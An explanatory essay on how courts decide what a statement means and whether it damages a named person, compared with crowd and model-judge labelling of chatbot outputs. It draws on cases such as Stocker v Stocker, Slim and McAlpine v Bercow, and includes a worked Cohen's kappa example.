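# Judging whether generated statements about real people are damaging: defamation law's tests and crowd labels

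## How damage to a person's name is judged in law and in model testing

Defamation law protects people's reputations against damaging statements. Over centuries, courts have developed set ways of deciding what a sentence means and whether that meaning would damage the person it concerns. Chatbot developers have to make the same two decisions when they test what a model writes about real people. They usually either pay people without legal training to label the outputs or have a second model do it.

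In August 2024 a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, who Arve Hjalmar Holmen was. According to the answer, reproduced in the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, two boys aged 7 and 10 had been "tragically found dead in a pond" near their home in Trondheim, and Holmen, their father, was serving 21 years for murdering them and trying to murder a third son. None of this had happened. A false statement that a language model produces as if it were fact is usually called a hallucination. The digital rights group noyb took up Holmen's case, and its announcement, *AI hallucinations* (2025), lists the number and gender of his children and the name of his home town among the answer's true details.

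A lawyer would take the output apart into six questions.

1. Whom is it about? A full name and the right home town leave little doubt.
2. What does it mean? That Holmen murdered two of his children. Few texts are this blunt.
3. Is that meaning damaging? Plainly.
4. Is it false? Yes, but nobody could tell that from reading it.
5. Who read it? At the time, as far as the published accounts go, only Holmen.
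6. Who is at fault? That depends on what OpenAI knew or should have done, and on whether the law cares.

The lack of any other reader would have mattered in a claim for libel, which is defamation in lasting form, such as writing. In *Allen v Times Newspapers Ltd*, the English judge Warby (2019) said that a claimant must prove that the defendant published a defamatory statement referring to the claimant to at least one third party. noyb instead complained to Norway's data protection authority under the European rule that personal data must be accurate. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI incidents, found no report of a decision or a fine.

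Warby's list omits falsity and fault. In England, truth is a defence that the publisher must prove, and Binns and Edwards (2024) note in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* that libel is a strict liability matter, with no need to show intention. American courts require the claimant to prove both falsity and fault. EFF's *Defamation*, part of a guide to internet law, lists the usual elements as a false and defamatory statement about another person; communication to a third party without a legal privilege; fault amounting at least to negligence; and harm, unless the statement is of a kind that needs no proof of harm. Public figures must meet a higher standard of fault by proving that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Adams (2026) restates this Supreme Court rule in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a Delaware case over 22 AI outputs about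 an American activist.

Most of what defamation law tests lies outside the text. Someone had to check the facts to know that the story about Holmen was false. Readership also needs evidence, which can be poor. Starbuck relies partly on a figure of 2,843,917 users that came from Google's own AI, and Google replies that the figure is unreliable. Fault depends on what a company knew and did. The text can partly establish identity. A name usually shows who is meant, but people share names, and Binns and Edwards mention an American lawsuit over an output that confused a technology expert with a convicted terrorist of the same name. If readers needed facts outside the text to work out who was meant, an English claimant has to prove that some of them knew those facts.

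Deciding meaning and damage normally requires none of this. In *Vince v Tice*, Warby (2026) says the judge mainly has to decide what impression the words would make on an ordinary reasonable reader, and as a rule may look at no evidence except the statement itself. In *John Alexander Melvin Hemming v Sonia Vanessa Poulton & Ors*, Warby (2025) called such issues quite simple, which they are at least for a specialist judge, and comparatively cheap to resolve, if need be on written submissions without a hearing. An evaluator who has only model outputs is in much the same position as that judge, so the main subject here is meaning and damage.

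A statement is defamatory if it is about an identifiable person and would lower that person in the eyes of others, whether or not it is true. An accurate report of a murder conviction is therefore defamatory, just as an invented one is.

### The legal vocabulary of meaning

Courts start from the natural and ordinary meaning of the words, which is what a reasonable reader without special knowledge would take them to say or imply. An invented example is the sentence "Pell took over the café's till in March, and by June a third of the takings had gone and the owner had changed the locks." Most readers would infer that Pell is suspected of theft, even though the word "theft" does not appear, and that implication is part of the ordinary meaning.

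Courts interpret a statement as an imagined "reasonable reader" would. The *Allen* ruling adopts a much-used description of this reader as someone who can read between the lines and indulges in some loose thinking, but is neither naive nor "avid for scandal". A naive reader would see only a run of bad luck in the sentence about the till, while a reader avid for scandal would conclude from "Pell left the café in June" that the owner had caught Pell stealing. English judges know that real readerships include both kinds of reader, but under the single meaning rule they still settle on one meaning.

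In the strict legal sense, an innuendo is a defamatory meaning that only readers with certain outside knowledge would see. In conversation the word covers any sly hint, but in law a hint that any reader could pick up is part of the statement's ordinary meaning. For example, "Dr Amery spent Friday evening at a wine tasting" is harmless except to readers who know that Dr Amery was the surgeon on call that night. The claimant must prove the outside facts, as Lewis (2024) explains in *Dale Vince OBE v Associated Newspapers Limited*, and must show that a reasonable person who knew them would draw the damaging conclusion. An evaluator who has only the text therefore cannot fully rule out an innuendo.

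The imputation is the charge a statement makes, put in the court's or the evaluator's own words. For the sentence about the till, it might be: "There are reasonable grounds to suspect that Pell stole from the café." Whoever drafts it must decide how strong the charge is. English lawyers commonly distinguish guilt, reasonable grounds to suspect, and mere grounds to investigate, though Warby warns in *Allen* that not every statement fits one of these levels. In *Vince v Tice*, the politician Richard Tice had posted that a "major Labour donor is pro the murderous antisemitic Hamas", followed by "Mmmm". The trial judge's version was that Dale Vince "supports the murderous and antisemitic terrorist organisation Hamas". This changes little, but it puts the charge in a plain sentence about a named man, so other people can argue over whether it is the right one.

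The law also separates statements of fact from opinions. "Pell shouted at three customers on Sunday" is a statement of fact, and "Pell's behaviour was a disgrace" is an opinion. One text often contains both. In *Paul Currie v Soho Theatre Company Limited*, Singh (2026) upheld a judge's ruling on a theatre's press release about a comedian. The judge had treated the allegation that the comedian verbally abused Jewish members of the audience and aggressively demanded that they leave as a statement of fact, and the charge that this was antisemitic and appalling as opinion. He had found the whole meaning defamatory. The distinction matters in England because honest opinion has its own defence. American courts go further. CALI's *Introduction to Defamation’s Elements at Common Law (Until 1964)*, from a law textbook, says that a mere opinion which implies no facts is not actionable at all. Anyone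 who wants labels for "defamatory" has to choose between these rules before labelling starts.

After identifying the imputation, the court can consider whether it is damaging. The common-law test in *Allen* is whether the imputation would tend to lower the claimant in the estimation of right-thinking people generally, and by enough to matter. The claimant does not need to produce anyone whose attitude actually changed. A 2013 statute added a stricter requirement of serious harm.

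In *Allen*, Warby separates an implication, which the words convey, from an inference, which a reader reaches by adding something, such as an outside fact or a moral or political value. Henshilwood (2019) quotes a libel ruling that illustrates this. A reader might think the claimant's alleged behaviour "selfish", but that is the reader's personal judgment, not part of the text's meaning, unless the text states or implies it. When labellers rate how harmful they find a statement, their answers will mix implications with inferences.

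### Crowd annotation and agreement

In crowd annotation, each item is typically one model output, perhaps with the prompt that led to it. Several labellers judge each item independently, following a written guideline that defines the categories. The organisers then combine the answers into one label or score by majority vote, by averaging, or by sending disagreements to an adjudicator. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), a project on when a safety system should intervene, used adjudication. Its two annotators chose between allowing, warning, reviewing and refusing, and gave the same initial label to 23,787 of 27,819 items (85.5%). The 4,032 disagreements went to adjudication, along with 932 items on which they agreed but a model's assessment differed. This process assigns each item a category, but labellers, unlike judges, do not normally have to write down what the item means.

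A figure like 85.5% is hard to interpret alone, because two people who label at random will also agree quite often, especially if one label is much commoner than the other. The standard correction for two labellers is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which they agreed, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance, given how often each used each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb that a kappa above 0.6 is acceptable and one above 0.8 is strong.

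Suppose two labellers sort 100 generated statements into "damaging" and "harmless". They agree that 10 are damaging and 80 are harmless, and they disagree on the other 10, of which each labeller calls five damaging. The observed agreement, $p_o$, is therefore 0.90. Each labeller has called 15 statements damaging. Two people labelling at random at that rate would both say "damaging" with probability 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 and both say "harmless" with probability 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, so the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is 0.745. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. The second row below shows the same calculation for a batch with fewer damaging statements.

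| Batch | Both "damaging" | Split | Both "harmless" | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 | 80 | 90% | 74.5% | 0.61 |
| Second | 1 | 10 | 89 | 90% | 88.7% | 0.11 |

Raw agreement is the same in both batches, but kappa is much lower in the second. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) cautions that chance-corrected scores can be misleadingly low when one label dominates, as it often does in safety testing, so it reports raw agreement as well. That is sensible, but the low score in this example reflects real disagreement, because the labellers agreed on only one of the 11 statements that at least one of them flagged in the second batch.

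For larger groups, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which makes a similar correction and can be calculated even when some labels are missing. Alpha can be low for interpretive work. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports values of 0.15 to 0.3 for crowd workers judging how truthful public statements were. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) is closer to the problem of implied meaning, since its annotators looked for arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. Alpha ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 across batches under the same guidelines, mainly because of who was in each group rather than differences in the texts.

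High agreement among labellers would not prove their labels right, because labellers who are all avid for scandal can agree perfectly and still all be wrong by a court's standard. In English courts, one judge reads the words and reports an impression, and nobody measures how often a second judge would have read them the same way. If there is no error of law, an appeal succeeds only if the judge's reading was outside the range open to a reasonable judge.

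A model judge is a language model that labels or scores another model's outputs. The tester puts the item and the criterion into a prompt and takes the model's answer as the label. Researchers can then treat the model as one more annotator. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) computes alpha for a group of human annotators plus the model, to see whether the model agrees with people as well as they agree with one another.

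### Three ways of replacing the crowd

Developers already test for damage to named people's reputations. For example, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on an open model family, includes a check on whether a prompt can lead the model to invent a lawsuit against a real person. Someone still has to choose a standard for deciding which outputs are damaging. Could labels based on the legal tests of meaning and damage replace the ones that crowds supply now?

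Whether a statement is damaging is a narrower question than whether anyone would win in court. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) examines the harms that testers deliberately try to provoke in models, including defamatory hallucinations, under American liability law, and finds many roadblocks to holding anyone liable. A claim can fail because no one was at fault or no third party read the statement, even when the output has a meaning that a careful developer would want to catch. The story about Holmen is an example.

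The most literal replacement would have lawyers do the labelling. They would read each output without preparation, as judges do, and then write out the imputation. This would be expensive for a test set of tens of thousands of items. The reasonable reader is also not a lawyer. Lord Devlin observed in a 1964 libel case, quoted in Singh, that "the layman reads in an implication much more freely". A panel of lawyers might therefore miss the hints that do the damage, unless its members had learned to set their professional habits aside.

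Another option is to keep the crowd labellers but change the questions. Instead of "Is this harmful?", labellers would answer "Would an ordinary reader take this to mean that Pell is suspected of theft?" and then "Would that lower Pell in the eyes of others?" Labellers are lay readers, as the legal test requires, and the narrower wording may leave less room for private moral reactions. But Devlin also remarked that lay people are especially prone to read in an implication when it is derogatory, and even a majority of labellers can fall short of the legal standard of reasonableness.

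A model can also apply the legal test itself. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), an entry in a German text-classification competition, prompts a model to act as an expert on the insult and defamation offences in the German Criminal Code and answer "True" or "False" for each post. This costs far less than a panel of lawyers, but a one-word answer doesn't state the imputation. In the *Hemming* appeal, Warby insisted that a ruling on meaning must state the imputation precisely, because anything less invites further dispute. A reviewer who sees only "True" cannot tell which meaning the model gave the post. The wording of the test matters as much, because one version of the competition prompt restricts the offences to value judgements and excludes factual claims. A model that followed that version exactly would answer "False" for the story about Holmen, because the whole accusation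 is a factual claim.

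## Stocker v Stocker: how a court settles on one ordinary meaning

The exact meaning a court gives a statement can decide a defamation case, even when every meaning it considers is damaging. On 23 December 2012 Nicola Stocker got into an exchange on Facebook with Deborah Bligh, the new partner of her former husband, Ronald Stocker. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *He tried to strangle me* (2019), the two women commented on each other's posts for 2 hours and 18 minutes. Nicola Stocker wrote that Ronald had "tried to strangle me". She also mentioned threats, "gun issues" and a police view that he had broken a non-molestation order.

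Ronald Stocker sued for libel, and the dispute lasted 76 months, according to Cox in the *Law Gazette*. He said the words meant that he had tried to kill her. She said they meant that he had gripped her neck violently enough to make her fear for her life. The difference mattered because truth is a defence. Police officers had seen red marks on her neck after a quarrel in March 2003, so she had a good chance of proving a grip and very little chance of proving attempted murder. A labeller asked only whether the post was damaging could have answered "yes" on either reading, so that answer would not have resolved the dispute over meaning.

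### What went wrong with the dictionary

In *Stocker v Stocker*, Kerr (2019) gave the UK Supreme Court's unanimous judgment and described how the trial judge, Mitting, had reached his meaning. Before hearing any evidence, Mitting referred the lawyers to the Oxford English Dictionary, which gave two senses of "strangle": to kill by squeezing the throat, and to constrict the neck or throat painfully. He reasoned that if Nicola Stocker had written "he strangled me", readers would have chosen the second sense, because she was still alive. But she had written "tried to", and had also said that the police found handprints on her neck. Mitting reasoned that her husband had therefore succeeded in constricting her neck, so "tried to" could only refer to killing.

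Mitting thought Ronald Stocker had most likely put one hand over her mouth and the other under her chin, intending "to silence, not to kill". Her truth defence failed. The Court of Appeal said dictionaries have no part in finding the ordinary meaning, but it thought Mitting had used this one only as a check, and it upheld the result.

Kerr rejected both the method and the result. Mitting had brought up the dictionary definitions before anyone argued about meaning, and had treated the two definitions as the only options. Oddly, this made "he tried to strangle me", normally the milder accusation, far graver than "he strangled me". Mitting also assumed that someone who tries to do something fails to do it. Kerr's counterexample is "I tried to regain my breath", which nobody takes to mean that the speaker failed.

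A Facebook reader, knowing that the writer was alive, would take her to mean that her husband had grasped her by the throat and applied force to her neck. The reader would not analyse the post clause by clause or look up the verb. Kerr asked why she would not have said so if she had meant attempted murder. The truth defence succeeded on that meaning, even though she had not proved every allegation exactly as stated.

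Mitting's argument is a useful warning because it is easy to follow and each step looks reasonable. A labeller working from a detailed guideline could make the same mistake, and so could a model judge that works step by step from definitions.

### From first impression to one meaning

The usual statement of the proper method is a list of thirteen principles by the judge Nicklin in *Koutsogiannis v The Random House Group Ltd* (2019), a case about a book called *The Spider Network*, as Henshilwood notes. Warby reproduces the list in *Allen v Times Newspapers Ltd* and describes how judges commonly go about the task. Arranged as a procedure, it comes to roughly this:

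1. Read the publication and form a provisional view before turning to either side's proposed meaning. The judge's own impression counts as a guide to the reasonable reader's.
2. Take in the whole text, its context and the medium. A damaging passage can lose its force because of something else in the same text; lawyers call the pair "bane and antidote". Context can also make things worse, as when a harmless portrait hangs in a rogues' gallery.
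3. Add common knowledge, but no evidence from outside the publication. Ignore what the publisher intended.
4. Discard strained or forced readings. It is not enough that some person or other might take the words badly.
5. Consider the meanings that the two sides propose, without picking the text apart or reading it too literally.
6. Choose one meaning. It may be one that neither side put forward, but it can't be more damaging than the claimant's own version.

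In *Allen*, the court used this method to reject an elaborate argument. After the fatal 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in London, *The Times* called the architect Mark Allen a "Grenfell cladding boss" who was also a government adviser. His lawyers argued that his job title, the police investigation and the withdrawal of the insulation from high-rise buildings together meant there were grounds to suspect him of responsibility for the flammable product.

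Warby did not form that impression when he read the article, and he did not think an ordinary reader would get "so much from so little". The headline was about Allen's place on an advisory body. The police were investigating the fire, but there was no suggestion that Allen was a suspect.

Under Nicklin's list, a reader who always takes the worse meaning, or always the milder one, is also unreasonable. This rules out telling labellers "if in doubt, flag it" or "if in doubt, let it pass". A developer may have good reasons for either instruction, for instance if a missed accusation does more harm than a false alarm, but the label then reflects the developer's tolerance for error as well as what the words mean.

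### How the medium changes the reading

Kerr thought it "critical" that the words appeared on Facebook. People scroll through posts quickly and don't stop to ponder what they might mean, so the court should look for a quick impression. A newspaper article takes longer to read and leaves some room for reflection. Kerr drew on earlier rulings about media similar to Facebook. Warby had called Twitter conversational and had treated whatever else Twitter had shown the reader as part of a tweet's context. Another judge, Eady, had compared posting on online bulletin boards to chatting in a bar.

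The same words could therefore mean different things in different contexts. Mitting's reading of "tried to strangle" would be less far-fetched in a formal criminal charge, where someone has chosen the verb for its legal weight. A chatbot's answer falls somewhere between a formal charge and a social media post. It is conversational, but the user asked for it and may read it more carefully than they would a passing post.

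Labellers usually read under different conditions. They may see one sentence on a screen, with a question beside it and time to think. Kerr quotes a ruling on tweets in which Nicklin remarked that the ordinary reader has nobody at their side pointing things out. A question such as "Would an ordinary reader take this to mean that Pell is suspected of theft?" points out the accusation before the labeller has formed an impression. A procedure closer to the court's would show the whole output, ask "What does this tell you about Pell?", and only then ask about theft.

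### No evidence from readers

Under Nicklin's principles, neither the claimant nor the publisher can use readers' testimony or a reader survey to prove an article's ordinary meaning. Nicklin also warns judges against relying on loose impressions of what a publication's readers are like.

An English court therefore could not use a set of crowd labels to decide what a generated sentence ordinarily means. The labels may also differ from the legal meaning. In *Slim v Daily Telegraph* (1968), the judge Diplock explained that lawyers look for a "right" meaning, which need not be the meaning that any actual reader took. Checking a model judge against the crowd's majority therefore shows only how well its answers match the crowd's. To test how well it identifies the legal meaning, a developer needs reference answers from people who have followed the legal method.

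Those reference answers would not be the only acceptable ones either. Anyone testing a model judge should accept more than one imputation for some outputs, and show the "disciplined restraint" that Kerr asked of appeal courts.

The courts' rules of evidence do not apply to developers. If 95 of 100 labellers saw an accusation in a sentence and a lawyer saw none, the lawyer would have good reason to reread it, because the labels could reveal a reading the lawyer had missed. They would not establish whether that reading was reasonable.

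### Why only one meaning?

*Slim* concerned two short letters in the *Daily Telegraph* about vehicles on a public footpath in Hammersmith. The case digest *Courts to Settle upon a single meaning if disputed* reproduces Diplock's complaint that three judges and four barristers had spent most of three days on the wording of letters that each took at most a minute to read. Diplock accepted that different readers of a popular newspaper will understand ambiguous words differently, but said that in law "none of this matters".

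He explained the single meaning rule partly by professional habit, since lawyers use words to fix rights and duties and expect each text to have one right reading. He also pointed to juries, whose members in theory had to agree on every issue. Because the size of the damages depended on what the words meant, jurors had to agree on a meaning.

The practice is much older than Diplock's account. Sedley (2010), in *Ajinomoto Sweeteners v Asda Stores*, traces it to the early 17th century, when courts discouraged lawsuits by giving words the most inoffensive sense reasonably possible. Later that century they adopted the sense bystanders would naturally take, but still allowed only one meaning. The rule remains in England, but Diplock's explanation, which relied on juries, largely no longer applies because Parliament abolished the statutory right to a jury in defamation cases in 2013.

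In *Ajinomoto*, the single meaning rule defeated a claim over words that shoppers would understand in different ways. The supermarket chain Asda sold food in packaging that promised "No hidden nasties" and, typically, "no aspartame". A maker of aspartame, a lawful sweetener, sued for malicious falsehood, a claim that protects goods and businesses against false statements made with malice. The trial judge found that a substantial number of shoppers would take the packaging to mean that aspartame might be unhealthy, and that a substantial number would take it to mean only that the food suited people who objected to aspartame. Because the rule required him to choose one meaning, he chose the harmless one, and the maker lost.

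The Court of Appeal reversed that decision and refused to extend the rule to malicious falsehood. Sedley called the rule "anomalous, frequently otiose and, where not otiose, unjust". Rimer, another judge on the panel, doubted that any modern court would invent it. The maker's barrister had described an alternative for libel, in which a claim would succeed if a significant segment of reasonable readers would take a defamatory meaning, and damages would reflect the extent of the harm. The court had no power to make that change. Fieldfisher's *The overlap between libel and malicious falsehood* suggests that a later Court of Appeal decision narrowed even the limited exception for malicious falsehood.

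The rule's defenders make several arguments, some better than others. Asda's barrister said the rule is a compromise between judging publishers by what they intended, which would heavily favour them, and letting claimants rely on any available meaning. He also asked how writers could know what they may safely say if they had to answer for several meanings. A government committee concluded in 1975 that the ordinary-reader test comes closest to how the actual readers, as a class, are likely to have understood the words. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the ban on asking those readers, and with the trial judge's finding in *Ajinomoto* that there were two large groups of readers.

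In a Hong Kong case, the British judge Neuberger compared the single meaning rule to the search for one meaning in a contract or statute. Kerr doubted the comparison but thought the rule practical and workable. Neither side in *Stocker* had challenged it. Sedley himself accepted that the rule makes no difference in most defamation cases.

Crowd annotation often applies its own single meaning rule, the majority vote. If 45 of 100 labellers read an output as an accusation and 55 do not, the final label is "harmless" and the 45 are dropped from the data, much as Ajinomoto's worried shoppers were dropped from the case. Evaluators can avoid this by keeping the split, which is close to the barrister's alternative, but they would still have to decide which of the 45 had read the words reasonably.

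### Judge and jury in the United States

In most American states, the judge first decides whether the words are capable of a defamatory meaning, and if they are, the jury decides whether they were defamatory in fact. *Melvin M. Belli v. Orlando Daily Newspapers, Inc*, a federal appeal, describes general agreement on this division. The California ruling *Arno v. Stewart* likewise leaves the jury to decide how readers understood words that have both a harmless and a libellous meaning.

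Under a draft jury instruction in Utah Courts' *CV1607 Definition* (2022), the judge decides whether the words can carry a particular meaning and whether that meaning is defamatory. The jury then decides whether at least one recipient "actually understood" the statement in that sense. If none did, the claim fails. The drafting committee suggests that in mass-communication cases, the lawyers may also want jurors to consider whether that understanding was reasonable.

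In 1917 the Supreme Judicial Court of Maine put the jury's question differently. It said that no particular reader's understanding is decisive, and told jurors to ask what effect the words would naturally have on readers of "reasonable understanding, discretion and candor". This is close to the English test, but a jury applies it.

Utah's version takes readers' actual reactions into account, which English law does not. Crowd labellers still would not supply those reactions, because they are not the recipients of the statement. If a chatbot tells one user something about a named person, the jury considers how that user understood it, and a hundred paid readers can show only how likely the user was to see an accusation.

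### Illinois and the innocent reading

Illinois gives the defendant the benefit of some ambiguities. Its innocent construction rule began as an aside in a 1962 judgment, which said that courts must read words innocently if the words allow it. Judges applied this so broadly that, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Media Law Handbook Chapter 11*, they treated statements that an official had "fixed" parking tickets as innocent because "fix" can mean "repair". Donenberg writes in *The Reform of the Innocent Construction Rule in Illinois* that the state became "a virtual haven for journalists".

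The Illinois Supreme Court tightened its innocent-construction rule in *Chapski v. Copley Press* (1982), noting that critics saw the rule as a revival of the old English practice of choosing the mildest sense. Since then, an innocent reading has counted only if it is reasonable when the words are taken in context and given their natural meaning. The court added in 1989 that if an innocent reading is reasonable, judges must adopt it without weighing it against a reasonable defamatory one.

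The rule covers only defamation per se, where the accusation is so plainly damaging that the law presumes harm. The court justifies the rule mainly on the grounds of free speech and because a claimant who can prove actual financial loss may sue by another route.

Deciding what is reasonable remains hard. In *Tuite v. Corbitt* (2006), the Illinois Supreme Court considered a book about organised crime in Chicago, which said that mobsters facing overwhelming evidence paid the lawyer Patrick Tuite a million dollars in cash and then regarded their acquittal as "a done deal". The trial and appeal courts both found an innocent reading, and the appeal court said the clients could simply have been delighted to have such a good lawyer. The Supreme Court thought the passage plainly alluded to bribery because the book was full of corruption stories, and sent the case back.

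The court kept the rule itself in *Tuite v. Corbitt*, over a partial dissent by Justice Freeman, who argued that the rule was inconsistent with the US Supreme Court's free speech decisions. The majority also said that courts need not strain for an innocent meaning when a defamatory one is "far more reasonable", which is hard to reconcile with the ban on weighing the two meanings against each other. One way to reconcile them is to say that an innocent meaning so much less reasonable than the defamatory one is not reasonable at all.

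### One sentence under three rules

In an invented example, a chatbot writes, "Ines Marsh, the food bank's treasurer, spent two days helping police with their inquiries into the missing £40,000." In British usage, "helping police with their inquiries" is a euphemism for being questioned, often as a suspect, so the sentence could mean that there are reasonable grounds to suspect Marsh of taking the money. It could also mean that she was a useful witness, since a treasurer is an obvious person to take detectives through the accounts. The example assumes that both readings are reasonable, that suspicion is somewhat more likely, and that all three courts have readers who know the euphemism.

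An English judge must choose one meaning, and need not choose the innocent one just because there is one. On these assumptions, the judge would probably choose suspicion of theft, which is damaging, though another judge could reasonably choose the witness reading.

Under Utah's draft instruction, the judge would find the words capable of the damaging meaning and pass the case to the jury. This part of the claim succeeds if the only recipient was an employer who took Marsh for a suspect, but fails if it was a cousin who assumed that Marsh had been explaining the books. An evaluator who has only the text can determine whether the words are capable of a damaging meaning, but not whether the recipient understood them that way.

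In Illinois, the sentence is not defamatory per se, because the witness reading is reasonable and the suspicion reading is only somewhat more likely. The court in *Tuite* also considered what the writers probably meant. An evaluator judging a generated sentence would have to infer any intended meaning from its words.

| Rule | What decides the matter | Result for Marsh |
|---|---|---|
| English single meaning rule | The one meaning a reasonable reader would take | Probably damaging |
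| Utah's division between judge and jury | Whether the words can carry the damaging meaning, and whether a recipient took it | Depends on the recipient |
| Illinois innocent construction rule | Whether a reasonable innocent reading exists | Not defamatory per se |

The surrounding text can remove much of this disagreement. If the chatbot's next sentence is "They charged her with theft that Friday", the witness reading fails under all three rules. If it is "Her ledgers led them to a former manager", readers no longer have reason to suspect Marsh, although the manager may now have a complaint. A labeller who sees only the sentence about the inquiries doesn't know what came next, and may record an ambiguity that the chatbot's user never faced.

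## McAlpine v Bercow: hints, hidden knowledge and second-hand accusations

Sometimes a statement's meaning depends on context that readers already know but the publication doesn't include. On Sunday 4 November 2012 Sally Bercow, the wife of the Speaker of the House of Commons, tweeted to her more than 56,000 followers: "Why is Lord McAlpine trending? \*Innocent face\*". "Trending" meant that Twitter's software had listed his name among the topics that had suddenly become popular. The words between asterisks work like a stage direction, describing the expression readers should imagine on the writer's face.

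Tugendhat (2013), in *McAlpine v. Bercow*, held that the tweet meant that McAlpine was a paedophile who was guilty of sexually abusing boys in care. He was entirely innocent, as Bercow accepted soon afterwards. Tomlinson (2013), in *Case Law*, reports that Bercow was "surprised and disappointed" by the ruling but took it as the end of the matter, and that the two sides settled.

### How a question became an accusation

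Two days before the tweet, the BBC programme *Newsnight* broadcast an allegation by Steve Messham, a victim of abuse at a Welsh children's home. He said one of his abusers was a leading Conservative politician of the Thatcher years. *Newsnight* did not name the politician, but newspapers repeated the story and people on social media guessed at names. Messham had identified the wrong man.

McAlpine had been the Conservative Party's treasurer and deputy chairman, but he had left party work in 1990 and lived out of the public eye in southern Italy. Bercow's lawyer argued that she had asked a plain question with a deadpan face. He said that people trend for all sorts of reasons, and that few of her followers would have known what McAlpine did 20 years earlier.

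Tugendhat began by reasoning that those followers probably shared Bercow's interest in politics, so by that Sunday they knew about the allegation, the unnamed politician and the row over the BBC's silence. They did not need to remember McAlpine, because his title showed that he was a peer, and peers have generally held prominent positions in public life. He was not otherwise in the news. Someone who only wanted to know why he was trending would have had no reason to add "innocent face", so readers would take the phrase as ironic. They would conclude that he was trending because he fitted the description of the unnamed abuser, and that Bercow had supplied "the last piece in the jigsaw" by naming him.

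Nobody gave evidence about what the followers knew. The judge inferred it from facts that Bercow admitted and from press cuttings that each side selected. McAlpine's lawyer picked reports with identifying details, such as that the politician was a former confidant of Thatcher who had retired from public life. Bercow's lawyer picked reports that mentioned little more than a "senior political figure". The judge also had to assess the tweet by what readers knew on 4 November. Later that week a television interviewer handed the prime minister a list on which viewers could see McAlpine's name, and after that readers would have had to infer much less from the same seven words.

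### The limits of inference

Bercow's lawyer warned that if her tweet alleged guilt, it would be almost impossible to tweet about anything. He was adapting a line of Lord Devlin's from *Lewis v. Daily Telegraph Ltd* (1964), the leading case on how much readers may infer. In December 1958 the *Daily Telegraph* and the *Daily Mail* reported that the City of London Fraud Squad was inquiring into a company called Rubber Improvement, and both named its chairman, John Lewis. The inquiry was real, but two juries awarded Lewis and the company £217,000 in all. The House of Lords ordered new trials because an ordinary reader could not take the reports to mean that Lewis or the company was guilty of fraud. One of the five judges disagreed on that point.

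Lord Reid, another of the judges, imagined a group of ordinary people discussing the report. One says that if the fraud squad are after these people, they must be guilty. The others tell him to be fair and wait for a charge, since somebody may only have been stupid or careless, though they wouldn't trust Lewis in the meantime. On this account, readers could reasonably infer suspicion from the report, but not guilt. Devlin compared the reasoning to jumping two fences, from an inquiry to suspicion and from suspicion to guilt, and said a reader may jump the first but not both at once. He conceded that loose talk about suspicion very easily suggests guilt, and that anyone who wants to suggest only suspicion has to choose words carefully.

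Bercow's followers seem to have taken more inferential steps than that, but those steps were all about who the politician was. They did not have to infer guilt from an investigation, because the news already contained a direct accusation by a man who said he was the victim. Counting a reader's steps is therefore a poor test of whether an inference is reasonable. A better test is whether the words, or something the readers already know, support each step.

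### Facts that only some readers know

Tugendhat had to decide whether the *Newsnight* story was general knowledge or an outside fact, which would make the accusation an innuendo. He treated it as general knowledge among Bercow's followers, because his reasonable reader was one of them rather than a member of the public at large. The accusation was therefore part of the tweet's ordinary meaning. He added that if he was wrong, the tweet made the same accusation as an innuendo, but only to the small number of readers who already knew that McAlpine had been a prominent Conservative, since an innuendo claim doesn't count readers who don't know the outside facts.

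The line between general and special knowledge is hard to draw in the abstract. Devlin, in the House of Lords, advised lawyers to ask themselves whether they expect to call evidence of the fact. If they do, they are alleging an innuendo.

A 1929 case involved an innuendo that nothing in the words hinted at. Papers Past's *Peculiar Libel Appeal*, a New Zealand newspaper's report of the English ruling, reproduces a *Daily Mirror* caption to a photograph taken at the races. The caption named "Mr Corrigan, the racehorse owner" and a Miss Muriel Harrold, and said they were engaged. Corrigan was also known as Cassidy, and he already had a wife, Mildred. People who knew her as his wife could infer from the caption that he was single and that she was therefore living with him unmarried, a serious slur at the time. The Court of Appeal upheld her £500 damages by two to one. Corrigan himself had told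 the *Mirror* about the engagement, and the dissenting judge thought the newspaper could not have been expected to know about the marriage.

This case is among the hardest for a labeller because the caption does not mention the person whose reputation suffers. Even a researcher who checked every fact about Corrigan and Harrold might not think to ask about Mildred Cassidy.

Other outside facts are easier to anticipate. *Tolley v J S Fry and Sons Ltd* (1931) concerned an advertisement showing a well-known amateur golfer with a chocolate bar in his pocket. He complained that it implied he had taken money for the advertisement and so betrayed his amateur status. To see the problem, readers had to know that he was an amateur and that amateurs did not take such payments. A short fact sheet on each person in a test set could cover a profession and its rules, but probably not a secret marriage.

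### Repeating an accusation

Messham had made the accusation and *Newsnight* had broadcast it, but Bercow was still responsible for it under the repetition rule, which treats anyone who repeats a defamatory accusation as having made it, even if they try to distance themselves from it. Prefixes such as "I have been told that" or "It is rumoured that" do not help, as Devlin explained in the House of Lords. The publisher has to prove that the rumour is true, not just that it was circulating. What the rumour alleges still has to be established, because a rumour that police suspect someone of fraud is a lesser charge than a rumour that the person committed it.

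Tugendhat applied the rule by treating Bercow as if she had made Messham's allegation herself, with McAlpine's name added. Some reports had mentioned that the unnamed politician denied everything. Tugendhat thought this might reduce the damages but did not make the allegation less serious.

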